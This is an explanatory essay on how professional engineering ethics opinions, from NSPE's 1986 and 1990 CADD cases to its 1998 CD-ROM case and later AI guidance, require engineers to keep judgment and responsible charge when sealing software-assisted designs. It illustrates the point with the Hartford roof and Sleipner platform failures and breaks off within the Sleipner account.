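# Computing Tools and Engineering Judgment: What Professional Ethics Opinions Require, from Computer-Aided Design to AI

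## What do engineering ethics opinions decide, and what does an engineer's seal mean?

Professional engineering bodies hold that an engineer may use any computing tool but may not let it replace engineering judgment. In the United States, the rule developed through ethics opinions about drafting software in 1990 and a design CD-ROM in 1998. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), whose ethics panel wrote those opinions, published one on artificial intelligence in 2025. The rule matters most when a professional engineer seals a document. A professional engineer is licensed by a state or province to offer engineering services to the public, and the seal is the stamp and signature by which the engineer takes personal responsibility for the document.

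Suppose a program has sized every steel beam in a two-storey office building, checked each one against the building code and produced a full set of drawings. Every beam passed, and the building department will accept the drawings only with an engineer's seal. Whether a structural engineer may seal them depends on what the engineer knows about steel framing and how much of the design the engineer actually decided, and very little on which program was used.

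### What a program leaves to judgment

Engineering judgment is the use of training to decide which assumptions, methods and results are fit for a particular job when no rule settles the matter. Licensing law tends to assume this idea without defining it. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template statute from the council of US licensing boards, defines many terms but not this one. Its closest definition is of engineering practice, as work that requires education, training and experience in "the application of engineering principles and the interpretation of engineering data".

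Suppose one beam in the office building spans 8 metres and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. Before the program can size it, someone has to specify how the columns hold its ends. If the ends can rotate freely (engineers call them pinned), the largest bending moment, the quantity that mostly governs how strong the beam must be, occurs at the middle. It equals wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span, or 160 kilonewton-metres. If the ends cannot rotate (fixed), the largest moment occurs at the ends and equals wL²/12, about 107 kilonewton-metres, while the moment at the middle is only wL²/24, about 53. The same beam also sags only a fifth as much at the middle. The program will therefore pick a lighter beam if the ends are specified as fixed, and its arithmetic will be correct under either assumption.

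Real connections fall somewhere between these two ideals. A steel beam bolted to a column only through its web, the upright part of the I, turns almost freely. A beam whose flanges are welded to a stiff column hardly turns. If the model has fixed ends but the builder bolts only the web, the middle of the beam must carry 160, about 50% more than the 107 the program provided for. If the beam is modelled as pinned but built stiff, it sends bending into columns that nobody designed to resist it. The program gives no warning in either case, because the model itself contains no error. Somebody has to know what the builder will build and decide which idealisation is close enough.

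### Who speaks for the profession, and with what force

NSPE is a voluntary society, and engineers can practise without joining it. The society's president appoints the seven licensed members of its Board of Ethical Review. According to NSPE's *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path*, the society created the board in 1954 because engineers kept asking how its canons of ethics applied to particular circumstances. Much of the board's early work concerned advertising and competitive bidding. After changes in antitrust and commercial-speech law, the board turned more to professional competence, including the signing and sealing of documents.

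Engineers, public officials and members of the public submit the situations. According to NSPE, the panel considers each one anonymously and writes an opinion with facts, relevant Code sections, questions, a discussion and a conclusion. Some opinions include dissents. In the note that closes its 2019 opinion *Conflict of Interest*, NSPE explains that a case may be real or hypothetical and that the printed facts may not be all the facts the panel had. It describes the opinions as guidance for educational purposes. On the index page of its *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, NSPE adds that the opinions are not legal advice and that it keeps those from before 1980 there only for historical purposes.

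An opinion therefore records how a few experienced engineers read the Code on facts that may never have occurred. It is decent evidence of what the profession expects of its members, but poor evidence of how often engineers misuse software or how a court would rule. The opinions also change as practice changes. In Case 20-2, NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, the panel wrote that it had softened a 1986 conclusion in 1990 because the Code must reflect prevailing practice and must not impose an impossible standard.

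A licensing board is a public agency with power over engineers' licences. Under the Model Law of NCEES, the governor appoints its members, a mix of licensed professionals and members of the public. The board can subpoena records, and it can reprimand or fine engineers, put them on probation, or suspend or revoke their licences. Anyone may file a complaint. If the board brings charges, the engineer gets at least 30 days' notice and a hearing, and can appeal to the courts. The Model Law's grounds for discipline include sealing documents that the engineer neither prepared nor had under responsible charge and, separately, working outside one's areas of competence. Neither ground requires a structure to have failed. NSPE leaves enforcement to the licensing boards and sends ethics complaints to the state board with jurisdiction.

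The Model Law comes from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the autonomous regulatory boards of all the US states and territories. A majority of the boards voted to regard the Model Law and its companion, NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), as the "gold standard" for licensure, but the text binds engineers only where a legislature or board has adopted it, and each state can change the wording. NSPE points out in a guide to the stamp that an engineer licensed in one state is not automatically licensed in another.

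### The two Code provisions

Nearly every later dispute about software concerns two provisions of the NSPE Code of Ethics. Under section II.2.a, engineers may take on assignments "only when qualified by education or experience in the specific technical fields involved". Under section II.2.b, they may not sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or any document "not prepared under their direction and control". "Direction and control" refers to the supervision an engineer must have exercised over a document before signing it.

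Section II.2.b allows engineers to sign a design only if they are competent in its subject matter and it was prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who has designed bridges for thirty years may not sign a bridge design that arrived complete from a stranger, and one who managed every step of a foundation design may not sign it without understanding soils. For the office building, the engineer needs the education or experience to design steel framing, and owning the program does not meet that requirement.

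Neither provision mentions tools. The duties fall on people, and NSPE states in the closing note of its 2019 opinion that professional services "must be performed by real persons". It was referring to corporations, partnerships and government agencies, whose legal form does not relieve the individuals inside them of their obligations under the Code. The same reasoning seems to apply to a program, which is even less able to take over a duty.

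The NCEES Model Rules contain both duties as conduct rules that bind every licensee, in almost the same words but with "responsible charge" in place of "direction and control". The NSPE panel's opinions are advisory, but where a state has adopted the model text, its licensing board may well be able to fine an engineer for conduct that the panel finds unethical under II.2.b.

### What the seal certifies

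An engineer's seal shows the engineer's name, licence number and state, with the words "professional engineer". The Model Rules require engineers to seal, sign and date the final drawings, specifications, reports and calculations they present to a client or a public agency. A preliminary drawing doesn't need a seal if it is marked in large bold letters as not for construction. A digital signature must be under the engineer's sole control and linked to the file so that any later change to the data invalidates the signature.

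An engineer's seal formally certifies that the engineer did the work or had responsible charge of it. Responsible charge is the degree of control an engineer must have had over engineering work before sealing it. If the engineer neither did the work nor had responsible charge of it, the seal is improper even if the design is flawless. People outside the field often take the seal as a certificate that the design is right, and it does carry some of that meaning, since the Model Rules allow engineers to seal only documents that meet accepted standards and safeguard the public.

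In Case 20-2, a public agency's staff decided how to rehabilitate each segment of its underground utility lines. The agency then hired a consulting firm, whose licensed engineers turned those decisions into drawings. The firm's Engineer A was qualified to design such work and reviewed the drawings before they went out. When the agency asked for a seal, Engineer A declined, and NSPE's panel agreed that sealing would be unethical. Nobody claimed the drawings contained an error, but Engineer A had only checked that they matched the agency's directions and had made none of the engineering decisions. The panel warned that expecting seals in such circumstances can amount to plan-stamping, the sealing of documents over which the engineer did not have responsible charge.

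The engineer with the office building is in a rather similar position to Engineer A, with a design program in place of the agency's staff. The comparison is imperfect, because Engineer A could not really check the repair methods without data on the condition of the lines, which the agency never provided. An engineer using a design program can usually get the loads, the spans and the soil report.

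The seal also identifies who is responsible for the contents. In an opinion about a consultant who altered another engineer's sealed antenna drawings, NSPE's panel described the seal as a sign that the engineer is taking "personal and professional responsibility for the contents of the work". State rules can define how much of the work this responsibility covers. Under Iowa's administrative code (Iowa Legislature, 2025), it covers the entire submission unless the accompanying information clearly marks off a smaller area. An Iowa engineer who seals the design for a whole office building is therefore responsible for every beam in it, including any checked only by software.

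### Responsible charge in two wordings

The Model Law contains the older definition of responsible charge, "direct control and personal supervision", and states have added to it. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work. North Carolina's revised rule, described by the state's board in NCBELS (2024), still bans engineers from sealing work without direct control and personal supervision, and also requires them to have full professional knowledge of the work.

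On its own the phrase leaves open when the engineer has to be involved. In the Model Rules, NCEES fills the gap with four conditions, and the engineer must meet and document all of them:

- The client made the request directly to the engineer or to the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervised the preparation of the documents and had input before their completion.
- The engineer reviewed the final documents.
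- The engineer had the authority to make necessary and appropriate changes to them, and made them.

The conditions are the same whether the work happens down the corridor or at a distance.

The newer wording comes from NSPE's Position Statement 10-1778, *Responsible Charge* (January 2017), which the society revised in September 2019. In the current text, the engineer is "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or have supervisory authority over the people who make them. Reviewing documents after they are prepared, without taking part in the design, does not count as responsible charge. The panel remarked in a footnote to Case 20-2 that this goes further than the older definition.

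The position statement goes considerably further than the five words alone, under which an engineer could argue that a thorough check of a finished design is a form of control. A version of that argument once succeeded. The American Society of Civil Engineers, which can sanction its own members, discussed a case in which an engineer reviewed a set of plans, checked all the calculations, found them accurate and sealed them. Its conduct committee found no violation, as ASCE (2005) reported. The society's code at that time covered plans "reviewed or prepared" under the engineer's supervisory control, and the word "reviewed" left room for this argument in a way that NSPE's Code does not. Under the position statement, the same engineer would also have needed some part in the design, however careful the check. The statement adds much less to the four conditions of the Model Rules, because the second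 already requires input before the work is complete. Its main addition is that the engineer's involvement must start at conception. Like an ethics opinion, a position statement has no legal force of its own.

If an engineer lays out the framing of an office building, sets the loads, decides how each connection will behave, runs the program and changes the members that look wrong, the work meets either definition. Another engineer might upload the architect's floor plans for the same building, receive finished drawings and read them closely for a day. That is a review after preparation, which the position statement rules out, and it would be hard to reconcile with the second of the four conditions. It is less clear whether a program can be one of the "others" to whom the position statement lets an engineer leave decisions. The wording plainly fits junior engineers, but NSPE wrote it before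 any program could propose a whole framing scheme unprompted.

### Engineers without a seal

Canada has a similar system, in which provincial and territorial bodies license and discipline engineers. In many other countries, engineers do most of their work without a seal. In the United Kingdom, for instance, chartered engineer is a voluntary qualification for most kinds of work. Even in the United States, state laws exempt some engineers and organisations from licensing. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* recommends that states abolish these exemptions and require a licence of everyone in responsible charge of engineering that could affect public safety. An exempt engineer who lets a program make the decisions may be breaking an employer's procedures or a society's code, but has no licence for a board to revoke.

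## How did the rule arise in the opinions of 1986, 1990 and 1998?

The rule against letting software replace judgment grew out of a dispute over how closely a senior engineer must check subordinates' work before sealing it. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review gave a strict answer in 1986, and many engineers objected. The board softened that answer in 1990 in an opinion on drafting software, which also contains its first warning against relying on a program. The sentence that engineers now quote comes from a 1998 opinion about an engineer who had bought a design library on CD-ROM.

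### Plans that a chief engineer could not check

Case 86-2, NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, concerns the chief engineer of a large firm. The firm had so many projects under way that the chief engineer found it impossible to check each design in detail, and sealed some of the plans without doing so. Licensed engineers at the firm had prepared some of these plans but had not sealed them, and graduates without a licence had prepared others.

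On each project, the chief engineer helped establish the concept and the design requirements, reviewed elements of the design as it progressed, and answered technical questions. The chief engineer trusted the people hired to do the rest, and believed that this was enough both ethically and legally.

To decide whether it was, the NSPE panel looked up "direction" and "control" in Webster's New Collegiate Dictionary, which defined direction as "guidance or supervision of action or conduct" and control as "the authority to guide or manage". The panel inferred that the two words together suggest an engineer must "perform all tasks related to the preparation" of the drawings before sealing them. This inference is odd because the definitions, if anything, support the chief engineer's position. People guide, supervise and manage the work of others, and nobody needs authority to manage a drawing they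 are making alone.

The panel had better support in the NCEES Model Law, which already defined responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. That definition is hard to reconcile with plans that the sealing engineer never examined closely. The panel also relied on section II.2.c of the Code, which lets one engineer seal the documents for a whole project as long as every technical part is "signed and sealed only by the qualified engineers" who prepared it. NSPE's directors had added the word "only" in January 1985 to match Florida's registration law, according to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*. Under that section, the firm's mistake was not very hard to fix. The licensed engineers should have sealed the segments they prepared, and the graduates should have worked under the personal supervision of a licensed engineer who then sealed the result.

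The panel accepted that a large firm needs a chief engineer who manages. It said this person should help set the concept and requirements, review the design as it develops and be available for technical questions. The chief engineer in the case was doing all of that but had not checked the design in detail, and the panel found the sealing unethical for that reason.

Its conclusion was still ambiguous. NSPE's panel condemned sealing plans that the engineer had not prepared, "or which he has not checked and reviewed in detail". On a strict reading, either fault is enough to condemn the engineer, who must therefore both prepare and check the plans and may never seal a subordinate's work. On a lenient reading, the panel condemned only the sealing of plans that the engineer had neither prepared nor checked, so a detailed check would be enough. The remark about performing all tasks favours the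 strict reading, but the passage on the chief engineer as manager makes sense only on the lenient one. Judging by the reaction, many engineers read the conclusion strictly.

### Drafting software and a check "in some detail"

Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, followed four years later and was the panel's first opinion on computerised design. CADD is computer-aided drafting and design software. In the two-sentence statement of facts, Engineer A sealed documents that A had prepared with a CADD system, and Engineer B sealed documents that other people had prepared with one under B's direction and control. The panel approved of both. It had little choice about Engineer B, because the stated facts already included the direction and control that the Code requires. No drawing in the case was defective and no client had complained.

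The discussion went well beyond what the facts required. The panel regarded the earlier move from hand drawing to computer-aided design (CAD) as only a "drafting enhancement", a quicker way to draw what the engineer had already decided. It was more worried about CADD, presumably because the software now had some part in the design itself. An engineer using CADD needed the background, education and training to be proficient with the system and to know its limitations. The panel warned that CADD, if pushed beyond its role as a tool, "has a propensity to be utilized as a crutch or substitute for judgement".

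In the same passage the panel said that artificial intelligence, which it misprinted as "AE", would soon follow CADD, and wrote nothing more about it. In 1990 the phrase would have suggested an expert system to many engineers, meaning a program that applies rules written by hand from specialists' knowledge, so the panel was not predicting anything like a current language model. It did see that software was moving from drawing towards making decisions, and it directed its warning at that change.

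The NSPE panel also described how an engineer might come to misuse the software. Past experience builds confidence that the system gives good solutions, and the engineer is tempted to adopt one without having prepared or fully understood it. If a program has sized the beams correctly on the last fifty office buildings, an engineer who trusts it on the next one is making a fairly reasonable inference, not being lazy or ignorant. The inference fails only if the new building differs in some way that the engineer would have noticed by looking.

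The chief engineer in Case 86-2 had reasoned the same way about people, believing that plans by staff who had earned confidence did not need a detailed check. This resemblance probably explains why the panel spent much of an opinion about drafting software on a case that involved no computer. If confidence in good subordinates could not justify sealing unchecked plans, neither could confidence in a good program. But if the 1986 opinion required engineers to do all the work themselves, Engineer B would also have been in the wrong, and perhaps so would anyone who let a program do part of the work. The panel therefore had to settle what Case 86-2 meant before it could approve of CADD.

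NSPE's panel decided that engineers may seal drawings they did not personally prepare if the drawings were "checked and reviewed by the engineer in some detail". The engineer must also be competent, take full responsibility for the work product, and carefully direct, control and review the material.

The panel applied the same test to Engineer A, who had prepared the documents alone. Case 86-2 is most sensibly read to mean that work engineers had done themselves was ethically safe. After 1990, an engineer who works alone with a CADD system still has to check the output. The panel gave no reason for this, but a plausible one is that the software does part of the work out of the engineer's sight, much as a subordinate would. An engineer who enters the spans and loads and gets back a schedule of beam sizes has prepared the schedule in a weaker sense than one who worked out each beam by hand.

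### Clarification or reversal?

NSPE's panel said it had gone back to Case 86-2 because the opinion had caused considerable discussion. Many engineers thought it inconsistent with normal professional practice and feared that it put a large number of them in breach of the Code. The panel replied that the Code is not static. It must reflect "generally prevailing practices" and must not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard" if engineers are to go on respecting it.

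A good argument supports this. Large engineering firms depend on delegation, and a rule that nearly every honest practitioner breaks cannot distinguish careful practitioners from careless ones. A licensing board that enforced such a rule literally would have to discipline almost everyone or choose arbitrarily whom to discipline.

But prevailing practice can get worse. If most firms stopped checking their software's output, an appeal to prevailing practice would seem to require the Code to permit that too. The panel's benchmark of "reasonable and rational methods of practice" offers some protection, because a common practice can be unreasonable. But the panel proposed no test for deciding when one is, and its only evidence of how engineers worked was that many of them had objected. Its argument is strong enough to reject a standard that nobody could meet, but much weaker as a general reason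 to permit whatever most engineers do.

The panel insisted that it was clarifying Case 86-2, not reversing it, "particularly for those who were troubled" by the earlier discussion and conclusion. This description has some support. The 1986 conclusion already mentioned plans that the engineer had checked and reviewed in detail, and on the lenient reading such plans were always acceptable. The chief engineer had admitted that a detailed check was impossible, and so would probably fail the 1990 test as well. On this view, the panel only withdrew a careless remark about performing all tasks.

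But the panel's own words count against reading this as a clarification. Just before denying a reversal, it wrote that the *conclusion* of Case 86-2 "should be modified", and a clarification would not change the conclusion. The panel also argued that the standard was impossible to meet. That is a reason to change a standard, and the panel would not have needed it if it were only explaining what the standard had always meant.

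NSPE's panel wrote that if it were deciding Case 86-2 today, it would find the chief engineer's sealing of the plans "not unethical for the engineer in that instance", as long as the engineer had checked them in some detail. But the chief engineer had found a detailed check impossible. Either the condition fails and the sealing is still unethical, or "some detail" means less than "detail" and the chief engineer's partial reviews might now be enough. The panel didn't say which it meant.

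The clearest change concerns who should seal. In 1986 the panel relied on section II.2.c, which it read as requiring the engineers who prepared a segment to seal it. In 1990 it listed the section among its references but never discussed it. The following year, in Case 91-8, technicians carried out environmental site investigations for a fuel company. They made all the observations, took the samples and drafted the reports, and no professional engineer visited the sites. The engineer who supervised them reviewed the material and certified the evaluations. NSPE's panel approved, holding that a "careful and detailed review" by the engineer exercising direction and control fully complied with section II.2.c. That seems hard to reconcile with the 1986 panel's reading of the same section.

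Later panels described the change inconsistently. In NSPE's 1997 opinion, *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization*, the panel wrote that Case 91-8 had taken "a contrary position" to Case 86-2, but also that the precedents were not difficult to reconcile. The engineer in the 1997 case had been moved to another department in a reorganisation but kept directing a technician who designed small single-storey buildings, and kept reviewing and sealing the drawings. The panel had no objection. In the 2020 opinion on utility lines, NSPE's panel used both "modified" and "clarified" for the same change.

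NSPE can withdraw an opinion. In 1993, after a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over restrictions on advertising, the panel revoked two opinions that had treated aggressive advertising as inconsistent with the Code (NSPE, 2026). The society's history of the Code does not list a revocation of Case 86-2, and the society still publishes that opinion with its 1986 conclusion unchanged. An engineer who found only that page would learn a stricter rule than the panel has applied since 1990. It seems fairest to call the change a "partial reversal", because the panel abandoned the idea that the engineer must do all the work and relaxed the rule on who seals each part, but kept the requirement of a real check.

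A later case showed the limits of the looser standard. An owner asked an engineer to reconcile the engineer's original drawings with the completed building. The contractor, who was not an engineer, had departed from the design, relying on personal experience in construction. NSPE's panel found that it would be unethical for the engineer to reconcile the two without an extensive investigation. It read the 1986 and 1990 opinions together as requiring an engineer to be "squarely involved" in preparing the work or to be in responsible charge of it. Review could make up for not having drawn the plans only if the engineer had also directed the people who drew them.

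### The chemical engineer's CD-ROM

NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), Case 98-3, concerns a chemical engineer with no experience of designing or building facilities. The engineer received a mailed advertisement for a new CD-ROM that promised to let users specify, design and price any construction project by pointing and clicking, "no matter your design experience". According to the advertisement, someone who had never designed a highway had only to click on the "Highways" window. The engineer ordered the disc and began to offer facilities design and construction services. The panel concluded that this offer was unethical.

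The facts include no drawing, seal or client. Section II.2.a requires education or experience in the field, and this engineer had neither when the disc arrived. The panel didn't consider the quality of the standard designs on the disc, and didn't need to, since the offer would have been just as improper if all of them had been excellent.

A licence would not have helped the engineer either, and the opinion, which mentions only "a chemical engineer", does not say whether there was one. NSPE's panel noted that the society supports a single title, "professional engineer", for all disciplines. A chemical engineer and a bridge designer can therefore hold the same licence, and much of the responsibility for staying within their fields is their own. The panel added that the common title does not leave engineers free to practise in every area.

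NSPE's panel compared relying on the CD-ROM to buying a mail-order certificate from a "diploma mill", a business that sells qualifications after little or no study. Customers of such a business in effect certify their own competence. The panel reasoned that the engineer was likewise "self-certifying" by buying and using the CD-ROM, because the purchase had taken the place of the education and experience that make an engineer competent.

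The comparison is apt in that respect, but it obscures the difference between deception and incompetence. The panel had dealt with a real diploma mill in Case 79-5, NSPE's *Academic Qualifications*, though it did not cite that case in 1998. An engineer with a proper bachelor's degree and licences in two states had listed a mail-order doctorate in brochures without saying what kind of degree it was. The panel found this unethical because clients and employers would assume the doctorate was earned. The engineer had been deceptive but may have been able to do the work. Nothing in the CD-ROM case suggests that the chemical engineer lied to anyone. Even a client who knew all about the disc would have been hiring someone who could not tell a suitable highway design from an unsuitable one.

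A mail-order doctorate also provides no engineering knowledge, while a library of standard designs may be quite useful to someone who knows which design fits the site. The panel objected to the disc as a basis for competence. It told engineers who want to enter the field to seek appropriate education and experience and to be able to demonstrate them. Nothing in the opinion prevents an engineer from using software as a study aid along the way.

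### The precedents behind the decision

The panel cited three earlier opinions, none of which concerned software. The closest is Case 94-8, NSPE's *Competence to Perform Foundation Design* (1995). A contractor building an industrial facility had hired a professional engineer to design structural footings, the bases that spread a building's weight into the ground. The engineer's degree and background were in chemical engineering, and another engineer on the project could find no sign of later training in foundations. The panel held that it would be unethical for the chemical engineer to design the footings, and that the colleague had to raise the matter with the chemical engineer and recommend withdrawal. The colleague then had to go to the client and, where appropriate, the authorities, and leave the project if nothing changed.

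Without the CD-ROM, the 1998 facts are very nearly those of Case 94-8, with a chemical engineer proposing to design structures. The disc does not change the result, so in practical terms the 1998 opinion decided that buying a tool does not make an engineer more competent.

The other two precedents fit less well. In Case 71-2, NSPE's *Brokerage of Engineering Services*, a government agency asked fifteen firms about highly specialised work. Two of the eight that expressed interest named the same outside expert, who would have done nearly all the work. The panel found that those two firms should not have offered to lead the project if their only real service was to arrange for the expert. In Case 78-5, NSPE's *Post-Interview Change in Joint Venture Team* (1978), a public utility's screening committee told a firm that its team lacked experience in certain technical areas, and the firm brought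 in additional participants. The panel found this ethical and wrote that the firm had "no ethical choice" except to strengthen the team or drop out.

One of these precedents condemned two brokers, and the other cleared a firm that had done the right thing. Neither case involved an unqualified person who was going to design anything. The panel copied its summary of them almost word for word from Case 85-3, NSPE's *P.E. Requirement for County Surveyor Position*, where it admitted that their facts were "quite dissimilar" to the case then before it. It repeated the admission in 1995 and left it out in 1998.

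Together they still describe the legitimate way to take on work that is partly outside one's competence, which is to bring in people who have the missing knowledge while making a substantial contribution oneself. The chemical engineer could have worked with a highway engineer on a chemical plant that needed an access road, and each could have sealed the part they prepared. A CD-ROM cannot replace the highway engineer, because it can't hold a licence, seal a segment or notice that the site is unusual. The panel did not say this explicitly, but it is easily inferred.

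### The sentence that became the formula

After condemning the engineer, the panel wrote that its decision was not "a wholesale rejection" of computers, CD-ROMs and other advances, and that technology has an important place in engineering practice. But it added that technology "must never be a replacement of a substitute for engineering judgment".

Taken literally, NSPE's 1998 sentence forbids technology to replace a substitute for judgment. The panel almost certainly meant "a replacement *or* a substitute for engineering judgment", which differs by one letter. The sentence remains uncorrected on NSPE's website. NSPE's AI case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, quotes both older opinions. It corrects the 1990 misprint "AE" but copies the 1998 error, then paraphrases the sentence in the form that engineers now know.

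Most of the vocabulary was older than 1998. In Case 90-6, decided in 1990, NSPE's panel had warned of CADD as a "substitute for judgement" and had told engineers not to use such systems "as a replacement for professional competence and expertise". The 1998 sentence, the panel's best-known statement about tools, uses both "substitute" and "replacement", but the panel did not cite Case 90-6, its only previous opinion on tools. The drafters may have had the earlier wording in mind, or the phrases may have been in common use among engineers.

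The panel also did not need the sentence to decide the case. It had already found the offer unethical because the engineer lacked competence, and it added the sentence at the end to reassure engineers that they could go on using computers. The "crutch" passage of 1990 was similar, since neither engineer in that case had used CADD as a crutch. Lawyers give such remarks less weight than the ruling itself, because the remarks were not tested against the facts. That matters less for an advisory panel, but it helps explain why the formula is so general. The panel never had to apply it to an engineer who had used good judgment on some parts of a design and none on others.

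### Two rules in one sentence

"Technology must not replace engineering judgment" can mean two things, each supported by a different opinion. The 1998 opinion contains a competence rule, that a tool cannot supply competence the engineer lacks. This rule comes from section II.2.a and applies when the engineer takes on the job. The 1990 opinion contains a control rule, that a competent engineer must still direct the work and review what the tool produces. It comes from the "direction and control" wording of section II.2.b and applies to each document the engineer seals.

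A highway curve shows the difference. The smallest acceptable radius, in metres, is V²/(127(e + f)), where V is the speed in kilometres per hour, e is the sideways slope of the road and f is the sideways friction the designer assumes between tyres and road. With a slope of 0.06 and a friction value of 0.14, a design speed of 80 km/h gives a radius of about 252 metres. If the design program assumes 80 km/h but the new road joins two long straights on which drivers will travel at 100 km/h, the program's arithmetic is correct but the curve is dangerous, because at that speed it needs a friction value of about 0.25, roughly double the 0.12 that designers commonly allow.

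The chemical engineer with the CD-ROM could study the drawing for a week and miss the problem, because that engineer was never trained to ask how fast people will really drive there. A highway engineer would see the problem in minutes, but might seal the drawing without looking because the program has been right so often before. Although the danger is the same, the chemical engineer has broken the competence rule and can correct that only by learning highway design or bringing in someone who knows it. The highway engineer has broken the control rule and only needed to check the drawing to comply.

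If the next version of the program prompts for the expected traffic speed, both engineers are less likely to produce this particular bad curve. But the chemical engineer is still unqualified to supply that speed, and the highway engineer still has to review the result.

The two rules overlap, because nobody can control work that they don't understand. Case 85-3 illustrates this best, although the panel did not cite it in 1998. A county appointed a chemical engineer as its surveyor, a job that involved overseeing surveying reports and highway projects but not preparing them. NSPE's panel found it unethical to accept even this oversight role, because it could not see how someone without the background could "exercise the judgment and discretion required by the job". Competence is therefore necessary for control but does not guarantee it, as the chief engineer in Case 86-2 may show.

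The 1990 opinion deals with competence as well as control. NSPE's panel required engineers to know the tool as well as the subject, which meant being proficient with the CADD system and aware of its limitations. A structural engineer with thirty years' experience might easily meet the 1998 rule but fall short of the 1990 requirement in the first week with an unfamiliar program, because they don't yet know which value the program uses when a user leaves a field blank.

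How far either rule reaches is harder to tell, because the facts in both cases were easy. In the note to its 1995 opinion, NSPE limits the guidance in its opinions to the facts stated in each case. The stipulated facts in 1990 were that Engineer B had direction and control, so the panel never had to decide how much checking "some detail" requires, or whether checking a sample of the drawings would be enough. In 1998 they were that the engineer had no relevant experience. Neither opinion settles the case of a building engineer who uses a design library for a first small footbridge, understands most of what it produces and checks every sheet.

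## What went wrong with earlier engineering software, and what checks followed?

Neither of the cases in which NSPE's panel discussed software involved a collapse. The panel based its warning in Case 90-6, that a program can become a crutch, on a general sense of how engineers work. By then, investigators had examined one large failure of a computer-analysed structure, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, which collapsed in 1978. Another came the year after the opinion, when the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord. In each case the program probably solved correctly the problem that people gave it, so the findings only partly support the warnings about computers that engineers often draw from these failures.

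### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars, measuring 91 by 110 metres. Four pylons held it 25 metres above the floor. Its top and bottom layers were grids of 9.14-metre bars, connected by diagonals. According to *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001), the structural engineers, Fraoli, Blum and Yesselman, proposed this unusual design to save money and used a state-of-the-art computer analysis to verify that it was safe.

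The weight of the roof and any snow squeezes the bars of the top layer lengthwise. A slender bar squeezed this way fails by buckling, bowing sideways long before the steel would crush. An ideal bar buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the steel, I measures how well the cross-section resists bending, and L is the distance between braces. Doubling L therefore cuts the buckling load to a quarter. The design called for a brace at the middle of each top bar, which would have made L 4.57 metres. Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA), the firm that investigated for the city, found that the bars along the roof's edges had no brace at the middle, and that those further in had one that worked in only one direction.

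The computer analysis could not have revealed this. LZA found that the engineers' model contained only the bars of the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals. It left out the intermediate members that were supposed to provide bracing. It also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints, although some posts on the real roof rested on the middle of a bar and bent it. LZA concluded that a model with those members and loads would have shown the designers the instability and the bending.

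LZA calculated that the resulting overloads were 852% in the outer top bars on the east and west faces, 213% in those on the north and south, and 72% in the inner bars running east to west. It also found that the roof had begun to fail as soon as it was complete. Presumably the worst bars bowed early and shifted load onto their neighbours, since a bar carrying more than nine times its proper load could hardly have lasted five winters. The engineers had also put the frame's weight at 18 pounds per square foot when it was 23. On the day of the collapse the roof carried 66 to 73 pounds per square foot in total, about half of the 140 it should have been able to hold.

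The engineers had several warnings that they could have heeded without a better computer. While the frame was still on the ground, the inspection agency told them that some of the joints had sagged too much. Once jacks had lifted the frame into position, its measured sag was twice what the analysis had predicted. The engineers replied that such discrepancies between theory and reality were to be expected. Some discrepancy is normal, but the underestimated weight would explain only about 28% of extra sag, because an elastic frame sags in proportion to its load. They should have realised from the doubled sag that the real frame was much more flexible than the one they had modelled. Later the panels on the outside of the roof would not fit, and the project manager told the subcontractor to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay. A photograph taken during construction shows two of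 the top bars bowed.

The Hartford stadium roof collapsed at 4:19 in the morning on 18 January 1978 and hurt nobody. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* reports that more than 5,000 basketball spectators had been under the 1,270-tonne frame six hours earlier. The parties settled out of court after six years, so no judge apportioned blame.

Several parties shared the blame. The construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer to oversee the work, calling that a waste of money. The city's licensing department did not require its usual independent review for a project of that size. Some of the bars broke the steel code's rules on slenderness. The investigators also disagreed about what gave way first. A second firm, Loomis and Loomis, thought the bars had failed by twisting. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard, and the designers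 disputed LZA's findings altogether. But Loomis and Loomis agreed with LZA that gross design errors had caused a progressive failure that started on the day the roof was finished, so the evidence for bad design is much stronger than the evidence for any one mechanism of collapse.

### The Sleipner platform

Sleipner A was to stand on a concrete base 110 metres high, with 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. Between the cells were small triangular gaps called tricells. These were open at the top, so when the base was low in the water they filled with seawater, which pushed outwards on their walls. The designers could not simply make the walls thicker, because a base that is too heavy will not float. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, mention that the specified thickness of the outer walls was 490 millimetres rather than 500,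 which gives some idea of how much precision the designers believed they had.

On 23 August 1991 the crew was lowering the base into the fjord to prepare it for its deck. A tricell wall cracked under about 65 metres of water, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within 18 minutes, but all 22 people aboard got off unhurt. The wall needed to withstand 70 metres of water, and with the intended safety factor of 1.5 it should not have failed before 105 metres.

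The designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks, 23,000 in this case, and calculates the forces between them. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) summarised the investigation by Statoil, which was to operate the platform. In the area that failed, the designers' analysis had put the shear forces, which tend to slice through a wall near its ends, at only 53% of their correct values.

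An engineer could have calculated the correct value by hand and seen that the analysis was badly wrong. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis from an association for engineering simulation, treats the wall as a beam under uniform water pressure. By symmetry, each end carries half the total load. In this simplified geometry, the wall spans 5 metres and 65 metres of seawater exerts roughly 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so each end carries about 1,600 kilonewtons per metre of wall height. An analysis 47% too low would give about 860.

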